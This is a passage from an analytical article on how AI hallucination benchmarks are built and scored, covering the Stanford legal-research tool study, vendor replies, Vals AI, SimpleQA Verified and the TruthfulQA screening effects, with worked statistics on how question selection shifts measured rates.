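After registering the queries, the team could not quietly drop the ones that the tools answered well. Dropping 50 of the 131 queries that Lexis+ AI got right, on the grounds that they were too easy, would have raised its hallucination rate from 17% to 22%. Registration also distinguishes this set from the 40 prompts of 2023, which were chosen because a chatbot had already failed on them.

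Magesh and colleagues disclose two small exceptions. They ran one query, about abortion law, before registering it, and a single query can change a tool's rate by at most half a percentage point. They also edited 15 queries after registration. The registered plan allowed minor edits, and most of these look harmless. Ten of them reworded phrases like "the Southern District of Indiana" to make clear that the question concerned a federal court. But the team made some edits during the evaluation to "better elicit an answer with factual content", and a tool that gives more factual content has more opportunities to be wrong.

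Excluding the 15 edited queries lowers all four rates, to 16% for Lexis+ AI, 15% for Practical Law, 31% for Westlaw and 39% for GPT-4. (The 39% doesn't fit the counts by task, which put GPT-4 at 41% or above.) The edited queries may have been harder to begin with, so these differences do not measure the effect of editing. To measure it, the team would have had to run both wordings of each edited query.

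### The wrong product and the right one

The registered queries could be put to any product, and the choice of product caused the first public dispute. When the study appeared in May 2024, it covered only one Thomson Reuters tool, Practical Law, which draws on how-to guides and articles and has no direct access to case law. *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (LawSites, 2024) called this a comparison of apples and oranges. The executive's "nearly zero" had referred to the Westlaw product and, in context, to invented cases and statutes. One of the questions Practical Law had failed was why Justice Ginsburg dissented in a case where she did not dissent. Greg Lambert, who runs knowledge services at a law firm, asked Westlaw the same question, and it corrected the premise.

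Magesh and colleagues wanted to include Westlaw and asked Thomson Reuters for access three times, but the company refused. It provided access after the study came out, saying that Westlaw was "the right tool for this work".

Testing the right Thomson Reuters tool, Westlaw's AI, instead of Practical Law roughly doubled the company's hallucination rate on the same questions. It also roughly doubled the accuracy rate. *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (LawSites, 2024) led with the comparison to Lexis+ AI, which hallucinated on 17% of questions, compared with 33% for Westlaw's AI.

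Because the queries were already registered, the team could not have tailored them to Westlaw. However, the team scored Westlaw's answers after the argument had begun, and does not report hiding from the labelers which product produced each answer. It did recheck every hallucination label when it added Westlaw, and the results barely changed.

### Scoring, length and the GPT-4 prompt

Many answers in the study were partly right, so their classification depended on the scoring rules. An answer that omits something relevant still counts as correct, but one false statement makes it hallucinated, even if the statement is immaterial to the question. An answer with two important claims is incomplete if it cites a source that supports only one of them, and hallucinated if it cites the wrong source for one and no source for the other. Citing an overruled case also makes an answer hallucinated, though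 Magesh and colleagues acknowledge that such a case might still help a lawyer get started.

Some of the rules depend on small differences in wording. In reply to a false-premise question, "I cannot find any information on this topic" counts as correct, but "I cannot provide you with any information on this topic" counts as a refusal. Practical Law gave incomplete responses to 20 of the 22 false-premise questions. A more generous rule could have raised its accuracy from 20% to as much as 30% without changing its hallucination rate.

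The rule that one false statement spoils an answer is hard on long answers. Westlaw's averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Practical Law, and Magesh and colleagues suggest that this partly explains its higher rate. A rough calculation shows how much length could matter. Suppose errors occur at random, with the same frequency per word. Westlaw hallucinated in 44% of its complete answers, so if it had kept its answers to 219 words, the rate would have been

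$$1 - (1 - 0.44)^{219/350} \approx 30\%$$

Lexis+ AI's rate is 21%, so length would account for a little over half of the gap. Length can't be the only factor, because Practical Law wrote the shortest answers and had the highest rate of the three legal tools when incomplete answers are excluded. By the same calculation, Practical Law made about 3.5 errors per thousand words, Westlaw 1.6 and Lexis+ AI 1.1.

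Magesh and colleagues also had to choose how to prompt GPT-4, their baseline. The legal tools received each query on its own, but GPT-4 was also instructed to cite case law and "not hedge unless absolutely necessary". This was meant to make its answers comparable with those of the legal tools, which cite cases by design. But GPT-4 had no database to search, so it had to cite cases from memory while being discouraged from expressing doubt. Only 8% of its answers were incomplete, a smaller share than for any legal tool. Without the instruction, it would probably have hallucinated less and given more incomplete answers. The legal tools hallucinated less than GPT-4, but part of that difference is probably due to the instruction. Measuring how much would require running GPT-4 with and without it.

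### A different mix of questions

Registration fixed the number of queries of each type, but it couldn't ensure that the proportions were right. Hallucination rates differ a great deal between types.

| Type of query | Number | Lexis+ AI | Practical Law | Westlaw | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General research | 80 | 20% | 14% | 34% | 43% |
| Jurisdiction or date | 70 | 19% | 26% | 41% | 49% |
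| False premise | 22 | 18% | 5% | 23% | 9% |
| Factual recall | 30 | 3% | 13% | 17% | 57% |

A tool's overall rate is the average of its four rates, weighted by each type's share of the queries:

$$R = \sum_g w_g r_g$$

Here *r<sub>g</sub>* is the hallucination rate for type *g* and *w<sub>g</sub>* is that type's share. Readers can substitute other shares. The table below does this for Westlaw with two invented users, a litigator who mostly asks about the current law in one jurisdiction and a clerk who mostly checks citations.

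| Mix of queries (general / jurisdiction or date / false premise / recall) | Hallucinated | Accurate |
|---|---|---|
| As registered (40 / 35 / 11 / 15) | 33% | 42% |
| Equal shares (25 / 25 / 25 / 25) | 29% | 42% |
| Litigator (30 / 65 / 0 / 5) | 38% | 43% |
| Clerk (20 / 10 / 10 / 60) | 23% | 25% |

The same answers with the same labels give hallucination rates from 23% to 38%, and a lopsided enough mix of queries could give any rate from 17% to 41%. The rates for the litigator and the clerk also have a sampling error of about 8 points either way, because each relies heavily on a single group of queries.

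The clerk's lower rate is no reason to recommend Westlaw for checking citations. Westlaw hallucinated less on the 30 recall questions because it rarely answered them. It gave 23 incomplete answers, 5 hallucinated ones and only 2 accurate ones.

Westlaw hallucinated more often than Lexis+ AI on all four types of query in the study, so reweighting the types cannot reverse the two tools' order. Reweighting the smaller tasks within each type can reverse it, because Lexis+ AI did worse on some of them. Asked how one Supreme Court decision had treated another, for example, Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 8 of 20 queries and Westlaw on 5. The tie between Lexis+ AI and Practical Law depends on the mix of types. Lexis+ AI would look worse if the test set had only general questions, and Practical Law would look worse if it had only questions about a jurisdiction or date.

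GPT-4's last place also depends on the mix of questions. It hallucinated on 2 of the 22 false-premise questions, fewer than Lexis+ AI or Westlaw. When asked to state well-established legal rules, it hallucinated on 1 of 20 queries and Westlaw on 9. These numbers are small, but a test set made up of such questions would have produced a very different main finding.

### "1 out of 6 queries"

Magesh and colleagues say their figure is not meant as an unbiased estimate of how often these tools hallucinate on real users' queries. They designed the set to be challenging, partly because lawyers need research most when the law is difficult, and partly to test the companies' claims. Only the companies know what users ask, and those questions may change as lawyers learn what the tools are good for.

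This defense is sound for their stated purpose of finding out whether retrieval had solved hallucination. That didn't require a representative sample, because a tool that hallucinates on a sixth of a varied set of legal questions has not solved the problem, whatever the exact mix of questions. But the same article describes the set as representing "real-life legal research scenarios", which may lead readers to take 17% as the rate in everyday use.

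Stanford's publicity encouraged this reading too. Price (2024), in *New Findings*, reposted the university's announcement under its original headline, which said that legal models hallucinate in "1 Out of 6 Queries". The later headline of Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* changed this to "1 out of 6 (or more) benchmarking queries". The added "or more" covers Westlaw. The word "benchmarking" is an important qualifier because it identifies the queries as test questions, but it was added after the first round of coverage. Law360's *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate* rounded the figure up and left any such qualifier out of its title. The AI Incident Database, a public catalog of harms involving AI, logged the study as Incident 704.

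### The companies' replies

Thomson Reuters replied through Mike Dahn, its head of Westlaw product management, who had made the "nearly zero" claim. He reported an accuracy of about 90% in internal tests "based on how our customers use it". The tests used hundreds of real research questions, he said, with two lawyers grading each answer and a third settling disagreements. He suggested that the Stanford rate was higher partly because the study included types of question that Westlaw users rarely or never ask.

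The mix of question types cannot explain the gap by itself. In the published counts, Westlaw was accurate on 45% of the general questions, 44% of those about a jurisdiction or date, 73% of those with a false premise and 7% of the recall questions. No mix of these gives 90%. Even among the smaller tasks, its accuracy never exceeded 60% outside the false-premise group. Thomson Reuters must have used easier questions within each type, a more lenient standard of accuracy, or both. Dahn gave neither the questions nor the grading criteria, so outsiders can't tell which.

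In a later post, *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, Dahn (2024) divides errors into wrong references in otherwise correct answers, wrong statements in otherwise correct answers, and answers that are entirely wrong. He considers the first two fairly harmless, because a lawyer who reads the cited cases will notice them, and says that the third is rare. He argues that a single percentage lumps all three together. He has a point, since the Stanford definition treats a misplaced footnote and a wholly wrong answer alike. Still, several of the errors that Magesh and colleagues describe are serious, including four in which Westlaw stated the opposite of what a court had held. Their article's tables do not separate false statements from bad citations, so readers cannot use them to recompute the rates under a narrower definition. Readers could try with the released labels, but the team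 has withheld a random half of the data to keep future models from training on it.

Jeffrey Pfeifer, the chief product officer of LexisNexis, also questioned the definition, telling LawSites that the researchers had taken "a wider position on what constitutes a hallucination" and that the company's own analysis showed a much lower rate. He added that the researchers had tested the product before a major upgrade in late April 2024. This is a fair objection to applying the 17% rate to later versions, and it now applies to every tool in the study.

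LexisNexis's promise was narrower than many buyers probably realized. In *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, the company promises "not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free", which in practice means that the links lead to real documents. Magesh and colleagues object that a tool could meet this standard by linking to *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question. On the same page, LexisNexis uses the study as advertising, quoting its finding that Lexis+ AI gave accurate responses at more than three times the rate of Practical Law.

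### Other tests on legal questions

*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, found much higher hallucination rates for general-purpose models. It asked models direct questions about random federal court cases, such as whether a case existed or what the court had held. ChatGPT 4 hallucinated 58% of the time and Llama 2 88%. Magesh and colleagues cite the range as 58% to 82%, but the source of the 82% is unclear. A Canadian judgment quoted by Law360 Canada gives 69% to 88%, with ChatGPT 3.5 at the low end. Magesh and colleagues also describe their range as the rate "on legal queries", although a random federal case is usually more obscure than one a lawyer would ask about. Dahl and colleagues found that models did better on prominent cases.

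GPT-4's hallucination rate was 58% in the study by Dahl and colleagues and 43% in the later one. Much of the difference may come from the mix of questions. On the later study's 30 recall questions, which most resemble those of Dahl and colleagues, GPT-4 hallucinated 57% of the time. The match could be chance, since the interval runs from 39% to 73% and the prompts were different.

A more recent independent test produced more favorable results. In July 2025, Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, tested three legal products and ChatGPT for *VLAIR*, its 2025 report on legal research. Law firms supplied 200 questions that they considered typical of private practice. Lawyers and law librarians scored the answers without knowing which product had written them. The legal products scored 78% to 81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT scored 80%. Human lawyers working without generative AI scored lower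 overall, a result that LawSites (2025) reported in its headline, *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers*.

Vals AI averaged the evaluators' scores and gave partial credit, and a product could lose points for an omission or a failure to respond, so ChatGPT's 80% does not imply a 20% hallucination rate. ChatGPT's 80% and GPT-4's 49% also come from different models, questions and scoring methods, and ChatGPT could search the web. The models had certainly improved in the year between the tests, but these two figures can't be used to measure by how much.

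The mix of questions affects the average score here too. Only 14 of the questions involved the law of more than one jurisdiction, and scores on these averaged 14 points lower. If these questions had made up a third of the set, the average would have been nearly 4 points lower.

Vals AI used a more representative source frame than Magesh and colleagues did, but it gave vendors more control over which results appeared. It tested products only with the vendors' approval and let vendors withdraw before publication. Artificial Lawyer (2025) reports in *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* that at least one major vendor took part and then did not want its results made public. Legal IT Insider says in the headline of *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* that the market leaders were absent. If vendors tend to withdraw when they expect or see a poor score, the published average is too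 high for the market as a whole, even if every question is fair and every answer is scored correctly.

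## SimpleQA Verified: what removing questions did to the scores

Vendors in the Vals AI test could withdraw a result they disliked. A developer that builds its own test set has more control because it decides which questions to keep. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) at Google made such decisions unusually openly in *SimpleQA Verified*. They cut SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions, to 1,000 and published the score of Google's leading model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, after every step.

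### How OpenAI wrote the questions

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI made the original SimpleQA. Hired writers used the web to write questions with a single, unchanging answer, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). Each writer then saw four answers from OpenAI's own models and could keep the question only if at least one was wrong. All four answers came from versions of GPT-4 until near the end, when OpenAI replaced one version with the weaker GPT-3.5 to let in slightly easier questions.

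This is selection on failure, which means keeping items because a screening model got them wrong. It is a mild form, since one wrong answer in four was enough to keep a question, but it still makes the error rate higher than it would be on unscreened questions. Wei and colleagues checked whether the set was hard only for GPT-4o. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 29% right and GPT-4o 38%, so the questions were hard for other companies' models too. We can't tell from these scores how much of the difficulty came from the screening.

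A second person answered every question independently, and OpenAI dropped the questions on which the two disagreed. A third person then answered a random sample of 1,000 questions. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) uses the disagreements in this last check to estimate that about 3% of the questions are faulty.

### What the F1 score rewards

OpenAI and Google both use a model as the judge and combine two percentages, the share of all questions that the model answered correctly and the share of attempted questions that it answered correctly. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays close to the lower of the two. With *C* correct answers, *A* attempts and *N* questions, it simplifies to

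$$F_1 = \frac{2C}{N + A}$$

The F1 score counts an abstention as half a wrong answer. The pharmacist's trial, with 60 correct answers, 25 wrong ones and 15 abstentions, would score 120/185, or 65%. If the chatbot had guessed wrongly on all 15 questions instead of abstaining, its hallucination rate would have risen from 25% to 40% of all questions, but its F1 score would only have fallen to 60%.

Wei and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves a loophole for guessing. The formula implies that a model gains by guessing whenever its chance of being right is more than half its current score. At Gemini's score, a guess helps if it has a better than about 28% chance of being right.

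### From 4,326 questions to 1,000

The table follows the order in which Haas and colleagues worked.

| Step | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 | Change | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1% | | |
| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 | 54.3% | −0.8 | Measurement (duplicates) |
| Remove questions with similar meanings | 2,871 | 54.4% | +0.1 | Measurement (duplicates) |
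| Remove questions with similar wording | 2,664 | 54.4% | 0 | Measurement (duplicates) |
| Remove questions from sites that restrict AI crawlers | 1,855 | 55.0% | +0.6 | Publishers' preferences |
| Balance answer types and topics | 1,218 | 54.0% | −1.0 | Coverage |
| Remove or correct non-numeric questions with conflicting sources | 1,117 | 56.1% | +2.1 | Measurement (wrong answers) |
| Remove numeric questions with conflicting sources | 1,073 | 56.5% | +0.4 | Measurement (wrong answers) |
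| Accept a range for numeric answers | 1,073 | 58.4% | +1.9 | Measurement (scoring) |
| Remove easy questions | 1,000 | 55.6% | −2.8 | Difficulty |

SimpleQA's duplicates included 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, which Haas and colleagues blame on badly designed incentives for the question writers. A model that knows little about Colombian towns would lose credit 119 times for what is nearly a single gap in its knowledge. Removing duplicates also improved coverage by limiting the influence of any one writer's interests.

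Haas and colleagues next removed every question whose sources included a site that restricts AI training, a criterion unrelated to measuring hallucination. Website owners set these restrictions in a file called robots.txt, and a restriction on Google, OpenAI or Anthropic was enough to exclude a question. This removed 809 questions, 30% of those left after the earlier steps. It also changed what the test measures, since the set now leaves out facts that come from those publishers.

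This barely made the set easier for Gemini, even though models have had less chance to learn what those sites contain. Gemini attempted 99% of the final questions, so its F1 score is nearly the same as its share of correct answers, and its accuracy on the removed questions can be estimated from the counts. It got about 53% of the 809 removed questions right, compared with 55% of those that stayed, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

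Balancing the set reduced the share of questions that ask for a date from 33% to about 22% and increased the shares that ask for numbers and places. A proportion of date questions can be correct only if there is a target quantity to match, and Haas and colleagues aimed for an even spread rather than the mix that users ask.

### Finding the wrong answers

To find faulty reference answers, the team compared the original sources with what several models found by searching the web. This method is better than the pharmacist's recheck, which covered only the questions the chatbot had missed. Gemini had answered only about 31 of the 101 removed non-numeric questions correctly (assuming that the team's corrections to other answers made little difference), which is consistent with many of them being faulty.

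These two steps removed 145 of 1,218 questions, or 12%, far more than OpenAI's estimate of 3% faulty questions. Google may have used a stricter standard, but its earlier steps probably also raised the share of faulty questions. When choosing which duplicate to keep, the team preferred questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered incorrectly. If a reference answer is wrong, all three models will seem to have failed, so the rule favors faulty questions along with hard ones. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports the same problem in image recognition, where about half of models' errors on a set screened this way were on mislabeled images. Cleaning the questions before choosing the hard ones would have avoided this.

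Some errors remained in the finished set. Haas and colleagues print six sample questions from it, and one asks for the latitude of Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi. The reference answer is 33.7738, which is the city's longitude. The correct latitude is about 14 degrees south, and a model that gave it would be marked as hallucinating.

The change to numeric answers removed no questions but raised Gemini's score by 1.9 points, or about 20 more correct answers. OpenAI's judge had required a number to match to the last digit. Google's accepts a range, typically within 1% for medium-sized numbers and 5% for very large ones, though small counts must still match exactly. A range is sensible for a population or a budget, but odder for a question that asks for the "exact number" of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, where any answer from 2,006,000 to 2,217,157 now counts as correct.

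### Why the average barely moved

By this point Gemini scored 58.4%. Haas and colleagues then removed 73 questions that the leading models could all answer. They explained that cleaning had made the set easier and that developers needed room to improve. Gemini had answered about 71 of the 73 correctly, so removing them lowered its score to 55.6%, half a point above where it started.

Across all 13 models, the average score changed by −0.3 points from the original set to the final one. Haas and colleagues describe the averages as almost exactly the same and explain that selecting hard questions offset the effect of the cleaning. They are right, but this means the stable average is not evidence that the choices were harmless. A team that stopped after cleaning would have reported 58.4% for Gemini and could have defended that number at least as well. Removing good questions because models can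 answer them doesn't make the score more accurate, as correcting faulty answers does.

The 2.8 points also understate the effect of preferring hard questions, because the team applied some version of that preference in five of its nine steps. It did so each time it removed duplicates and again when it balanced topics. If the team had chosen at random in those steps, Gemini would probably have scored higher, but the published scores don't show by how much.

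Removing questions also makes the scores less precise. At a score of about 55%, sampling error is roughly 1.5 points either way with 4,326 independent questions and 3.1 points with 1,000. The actual loss of precision is smaller because many of the original questions were near-copies of each other.

### Which models gained and lost

The average change is near zero, but individual models' scores changed more. The original scores below are calculated by subtracting the published changes from the SimpleQA Verified scores. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change (*p* < 0.05).

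| Model | F1, original | F1, Verified | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.1% | 55.6% | +0.5 |
| GPT-5 | 50.5% | 52.3% | +1.8 |
| o3 | 50.0% | 51.9% | +1.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 40.9% | 39.9% | −1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 38.4% | 34.9% | −3.5* |
| DeepSeek R1 | 31.9% | 33.3% | +1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 32.3% | 28.3% | −4.0* |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29.6% | 28.2% | −1.4 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 23.5% | 24.6% | +1.1 |
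| o4-mini | 20.5% | 23.4% | +2.9* |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.1% | 18.7% | −4.4* |
| GPT-5 Nano | 13.7% | 14.4% | +0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.5% | 11.1% | −0.4 |

If the new set were equivalent to the old one for every model, 13 tests would give fewer than one significant result on average, but four are significant. DeepSeek R1 also overtakes Claude Opus 4, and o4-mini overtakes Claude Sonnet 4.

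Screening is an obvious possible explanation for the decline, because GPT-4o was one of the three screening models, and a model should do worse on questions chosen partly because it failed them. For GPT-4o, the last step alone could account for the whole decline. It got 344 of the final 1,000 questions right. If it had also answered all 73 questions removed in that step correctly, as the rule implies, it would have had 417 out of 1,073, or 38.9%. Removing them would then have lowered its score by about 4.5 points, more than its total decline of 3.5.

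The Claude results also fit, though less directly. Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 succeed Claude 3.7 Sonnet, another screening model, and may well share its gaps. But Gemini 2.5 Flash, which succeeds the third screening model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, lost only 1.4 points, and GPT-4.1, a close relative of GPT-4o, lost 1.0. If similarity to a screening model were the whole explanation, these two should probably have lost more.

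Dividing the models by whether they reason, meaning work through a problem before answering, fits the score changes better. All seven models that gained are reasoning models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are not, and both lost. Two of the three screening models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are not reasoning models either, so the screen may have removed questions that such models find easy and kept some that reasoning helps to answer, though this is a guess from 13 data points.

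The other steps could also have affected models differently. A model that is poor at dates gains when a test has fewer of them. Abstention matters as well, because the Claude models declined about two thirds of the questions, and the published changes don't separate a loss of knowledge from an increase in caution. (GPT-5 Mini declined 60% and still gained.)

We can't tell this from the published results, because Haas and colleagues give step-by-step scores only for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They also give no scores for Gemini 2.0 Flash or Claude 3.7 Sonnet on either set. Scoring every model on the questions just before and after the 73 were removed would show the effect of that last step. Measuring the effect of the whole screening would require repeating the selection with three other models, or choosing questions at random, and checking whether the same models lose points.

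### When the builder's model comes first

Gemini 2.5 Pro led GPT-5 by 4.6 points on OpenAI's original questions and by 3.3 points on SimpleQA Verified, Google's edited version. A Google model leading a test that Google edited invites suspicion, but the smaller lead suggests that the edits weren't chosen to help Gemini against its closest rival. Google also published the scores for each editing step, which made its choices much easier to criticize.

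The screening was still asymmetric, because the team screened the questions against GPT-4o and then ranked GPT-4o on them, while the Google model in the screen was an older one that does not appear in the ranking. Gemini's lead over GPT-4o grew from 16.7 points to 20.7, and its lead over Claude Opus 4 grew from 22.8 to 27.3. Nothing in the paper suggests bad faith, but such an effect can occur without it.

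The choice of score helped Gemini's ranking more than the choice of questions did. Gemini gave a wrong answer to 44% of all questions and Claude Opus 4 to 16%, because Claude abstained on 64.5%. By this measure, Claude ranks first and Gemini fifth. When only attempted questions count, Gemini is first again, with 44% wrong to Claude's 46%. OpenAI had already used the F1 score that Google chose.

A company's models do not always rank first on its own test. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, released in November 2026, measures how consistently models answer easy questions. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reports that two OpenAI models lead it and that Google's Gemini 4 Neon is third.

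In December 2025, Google also released a broader collection of tests, described in Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025). Google's Gemini 3 Pro ranked first. One of the tests again covers factual recall, and *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) says the team again kept only questions that remained challenging for models. Half of these questions are private. Kaggle, a data science platform owned by Google, holds them and runs the models, which makes it harder for developers to train on the answers. The test still isn't independent of Google, and its builder still chooses the questions.

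### A test of knowledge in late 2026

Google DeepMind still lists SimpleQA Verified among its public benchmarks, but has used it less prominently. In December 2025 it reported 72.1% accuracy on the set for Gemini 3 Pro, up from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The results tables in its model cards *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (February 2026) and *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (May 2026) omit SimpleQA Verified.

The December figures are accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, not F1. Haas and colleagues had reported an accuracy of 55.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so there are two published results for the model on the same 1,000 questions. They differ by 0.8 points, which is more than the net effect of all nine steps on Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 score.

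The research group Epoch AI runs the set itself and uses the results in its index of overall AI capability. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page says that it also reports accuracy because this is easier to interpret. On August 27, 2026, Epoch began adding an instruction to every question. The instruction starts "This is a guessing game, not a test" and tells the model that wrong answers carry no penalty. Epoch chose this wording after testing nine wordings and the bare question on 12 models.

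When given only the question, models declined to answer at very different rates, which made their knowledge hard to compare. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 64% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%. With the instruction, the average rate across the models Epoch retested fell from 15% to under 1%. Epoch retired all its older scores because they were no longer comparable with the new ones.

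The new instruction makes the scores less useful for measuring hallucination. OpenAI wrote SimpleQA partly to test whether models can tell when they don't know an answer, but Epoch's version asks them to guess even then. A model that scores 70% under this instruction gave wrong answers to nearly all of the other 30% of questions, but it had been asked to guess. The score doesn't show how often the model would mislead a user who hadn't asked it to guess, and for a model like Claude Haiku 4.5 that rate could be very different.

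## Test sets built from questions that models got wrong

Choosing questions that models got wrong, as OpenAI and Google both did for SimpleQA, has practical advantages. If a chatbot hallucinates on 2% of ordinary questions, a pharmacist who writes 100 of them will find about two hallucinations, too few to study or to separate one good chatbot from another. Choosing failed questions also allows a shorter test, which takes less work to check. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) report that annotators took 25 to 50 person-hours per pass to check just 20 runs of AI research agents.

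Bang and colleagues want a hallucination benchmark to represent real use and leave models room to improve. Choosing questions that models got wrong leaves that room, but it makes the questions less representative, which changes the measured hallucination rate.

### How selection raises the rate

A model's answers can vary from run to run, so suppose it hallucinates on each question with some probability *p*, which is higher for harder questions. A builder asks every candidate question once and keeps those on which the model hallucinates. A question with *p* = 0.5 is then five times as likely to survive as one with *p* = 0.1. If the same model answers the surviving questions again, its expected hallucination rate is

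$$\frac{E[p^2]}{E[p]} = E[p] + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{E[p]}$$

Here *E*[*p*], the true rate, is the average of *p* over all the candidates, and Var(*p*) is the variance of *p*. The numerator on the left is the chance that the model hallucinates both times when asked a random candidate twice, and the denominator is the chance that it hallucinates the first time. Selection raises the rate more when the questions differ more in difficulty.

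Suppose there are 1,000 candidates, half of them easy and half hard.

| | Easy questions | Hard questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Chance of a hallucination | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| Kept after the screening run | 50 | 250 | 300 |
| Hallucinated again on a rerun | 5 | 125 | 130 |

The model's true hallucination rate is 30%. On the screening run, it hallucinated on 100% of the kept questions, because the builder kept only questions on which it hallucinated. On the rerun, it hallucinated on 130 of 300, or 43%.

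The drop from 100% to 43% is regression to the mean. When questions are chosen for an extreme result, part of that result is due to bad luck that doesn't repeat. If the developer had released an update between the two runs, the drop would have looked like a big improvement. Similarly, a useless remedy for hallucination would seem to cut the rate by more than half, unless the researcher also reran the questions without it.

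Regression to the mean disappears if the model gives the same answer every time. Each *p* is then 0 or 1, and the rerun rate is 100%. Many builders come close to this by turning off the randomness in a model's answers to make results repeatable.

Now let a second model answer the 300 questions. If it hallucinates with probability *q*, its expected rate is

$$\frac{E[pq]}{E[p]} = E[q] + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(p,q)}{E[p]}$$

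The covariance, Cov(*p*, *q*), measures how much the two models tend to get the same questions wrong. If the second model's true rate is also 30% but its errors are unrelated to the first model's, the covariance is zero and it scores 30%. It looks 13 points better than the screening model, although their true rates are equal. A model with a true rate of 40% and unrelated errors would also beat the screening model, although its true rate is 10 points worse.

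The rerun rate also depends on the screening rule. In this example, it is 38% if the builder asks each question five times and keeps those the model fails at least once, and 48% if the builder asks twice and keeps only those it fails both times.

### TruthfulQA's two halves

The best-known test set of this kind is *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), which was built to test whether language models repeat popular misconceptions. The researchers wrote questions that some people would answer falsely, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. They then put each question several times to the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and dropped the ones it consistently answered correctly, which left 437 "filtered" questions. They used what they had learned to write 380 more without trying them on the model.

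Lin and colleagues scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to be true, and counted refusals as true. Subtracting the average score from 1 gives a rate of false answers. They published average scores for the whole set and for the unfiltered questions, so readers can calculate the rates for the filtered questions.

| Model | False, filtered questions | False, unfiltered questions | Difference |
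|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B (screening model) | 85.6% | 71.6% | 14.0 |
| GPT-3 6.7B | 78.3% | 74.2% | 4.1 |
| GPT-3 350M | 71.2% | 62.2% | 9.0 |
| GPT-J 6B | 76.2% | 71.3% | 4.9 |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 71.1% | 70.2% | 0.9 |
| UnifiedQA 2.8B | 60.4% | 62.5% | −2.1 |

Lin and colleagues tested 13 models besides the screening model. The difference averages 2.5 points for these models and is 14 points for the screening model. The sampling error of a single difference is about 5.5 points either way, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If the filtered questions would otherwise have been 2.5 points harder for the screening model too, selection added about 11.5 points to its rate on those questions and about 6 points to its rate on the whole set.

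The effect depends on the prompt as well as the model. Lin and colleagues screened the questions with a standard question-and-answer prompt. When they gave the same GPT-3 model one of five other prompts, the two halves differed by only 1.7 to 7.5 points. The difference was smallest with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers. That prompt also produced the paper's best result, 58% true answers, so selection on failure had little effect on that widely quoted figure.

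Filtering did change one ranking. GPT-3 175B gave more false answers than GPT-3 6.7B on the whole set (79.1% against 76.4%) but fewer on the unfiltered questions (71.6% against 74.2%). Both gaps are small enough to be chance, but the order matters because the paper's main finding was that the largest models were generally the least truthful. The unfiltered questions still support most of that finding. On those questions, GPT-3 175B was less truthful than the two smallest GPT-3 models, and the largest GPT-Neo/J model was the least truthful of its family. Lin and colleagues had not screened questions against any model in the GPT-Neo/J family.

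The unfiltered questions are not a neutral sample either. The people who wrote them had just spent a long time learning which questions GPT-3 gets wrong, and they expected some models to get the new ones wrong too. The 71.6% rate comes from questions written to expose misconceptions, and Lin and colleagues warn that a deployed system's rate could be higher or lower.

Selecting questions that a model got wrong also makes a test set hard to rebuild. In *Benchmark Inflation*, Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024) tried to write new questions equivalent to TruthfulQA's, to test whether models did better on the public ones because they had trained on them. They had to leave out the filtered half because the version of GPT-3 used for filtering is no longer available. They also found that two other GPT-3 models did significantly better on the unfiltered half, as one would expect of models related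 to the one used for filtering. On the part they could rebuild, some models scored up to 16 points higher on the public questions than on the new ones. A test set that starts out too hard can thus become too easy once models have trained on it, and there is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel.

### Seventeen screening models

Screening questions with many models is one way to avoid depending on a single model's quirks. In *HalluScore*, Alansari and Luqman (2026) did this for questions in Arabic. They collected 1,500 questions and removed 347 that were ambiguous, duplicated or otherwise unsuitable. They put the remaining 1,153 to 17 models and kept the 327 on which at least three models hallucinated. They then wrote 500 more questions based on the kinds that had caused hallucinations, such as those involving false premises, exact numbers and obscure cultural terms, and scored the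 same 17 models on all 827.

The average rate of factual hallucination on the final set is 57.9%, ranging from 25% for GPT-5 to 85% for Noon, a small Arabic model. Alansari and Luqman do not give the rates on the 1,153 questions, but the screening rule puts a ceiling on them. Each of the 826 dropped questions fooled at most 2 of the 17 models. Even if every model had hallucinated on every one of the 327 kept questions, the average over all 1,153 would have been

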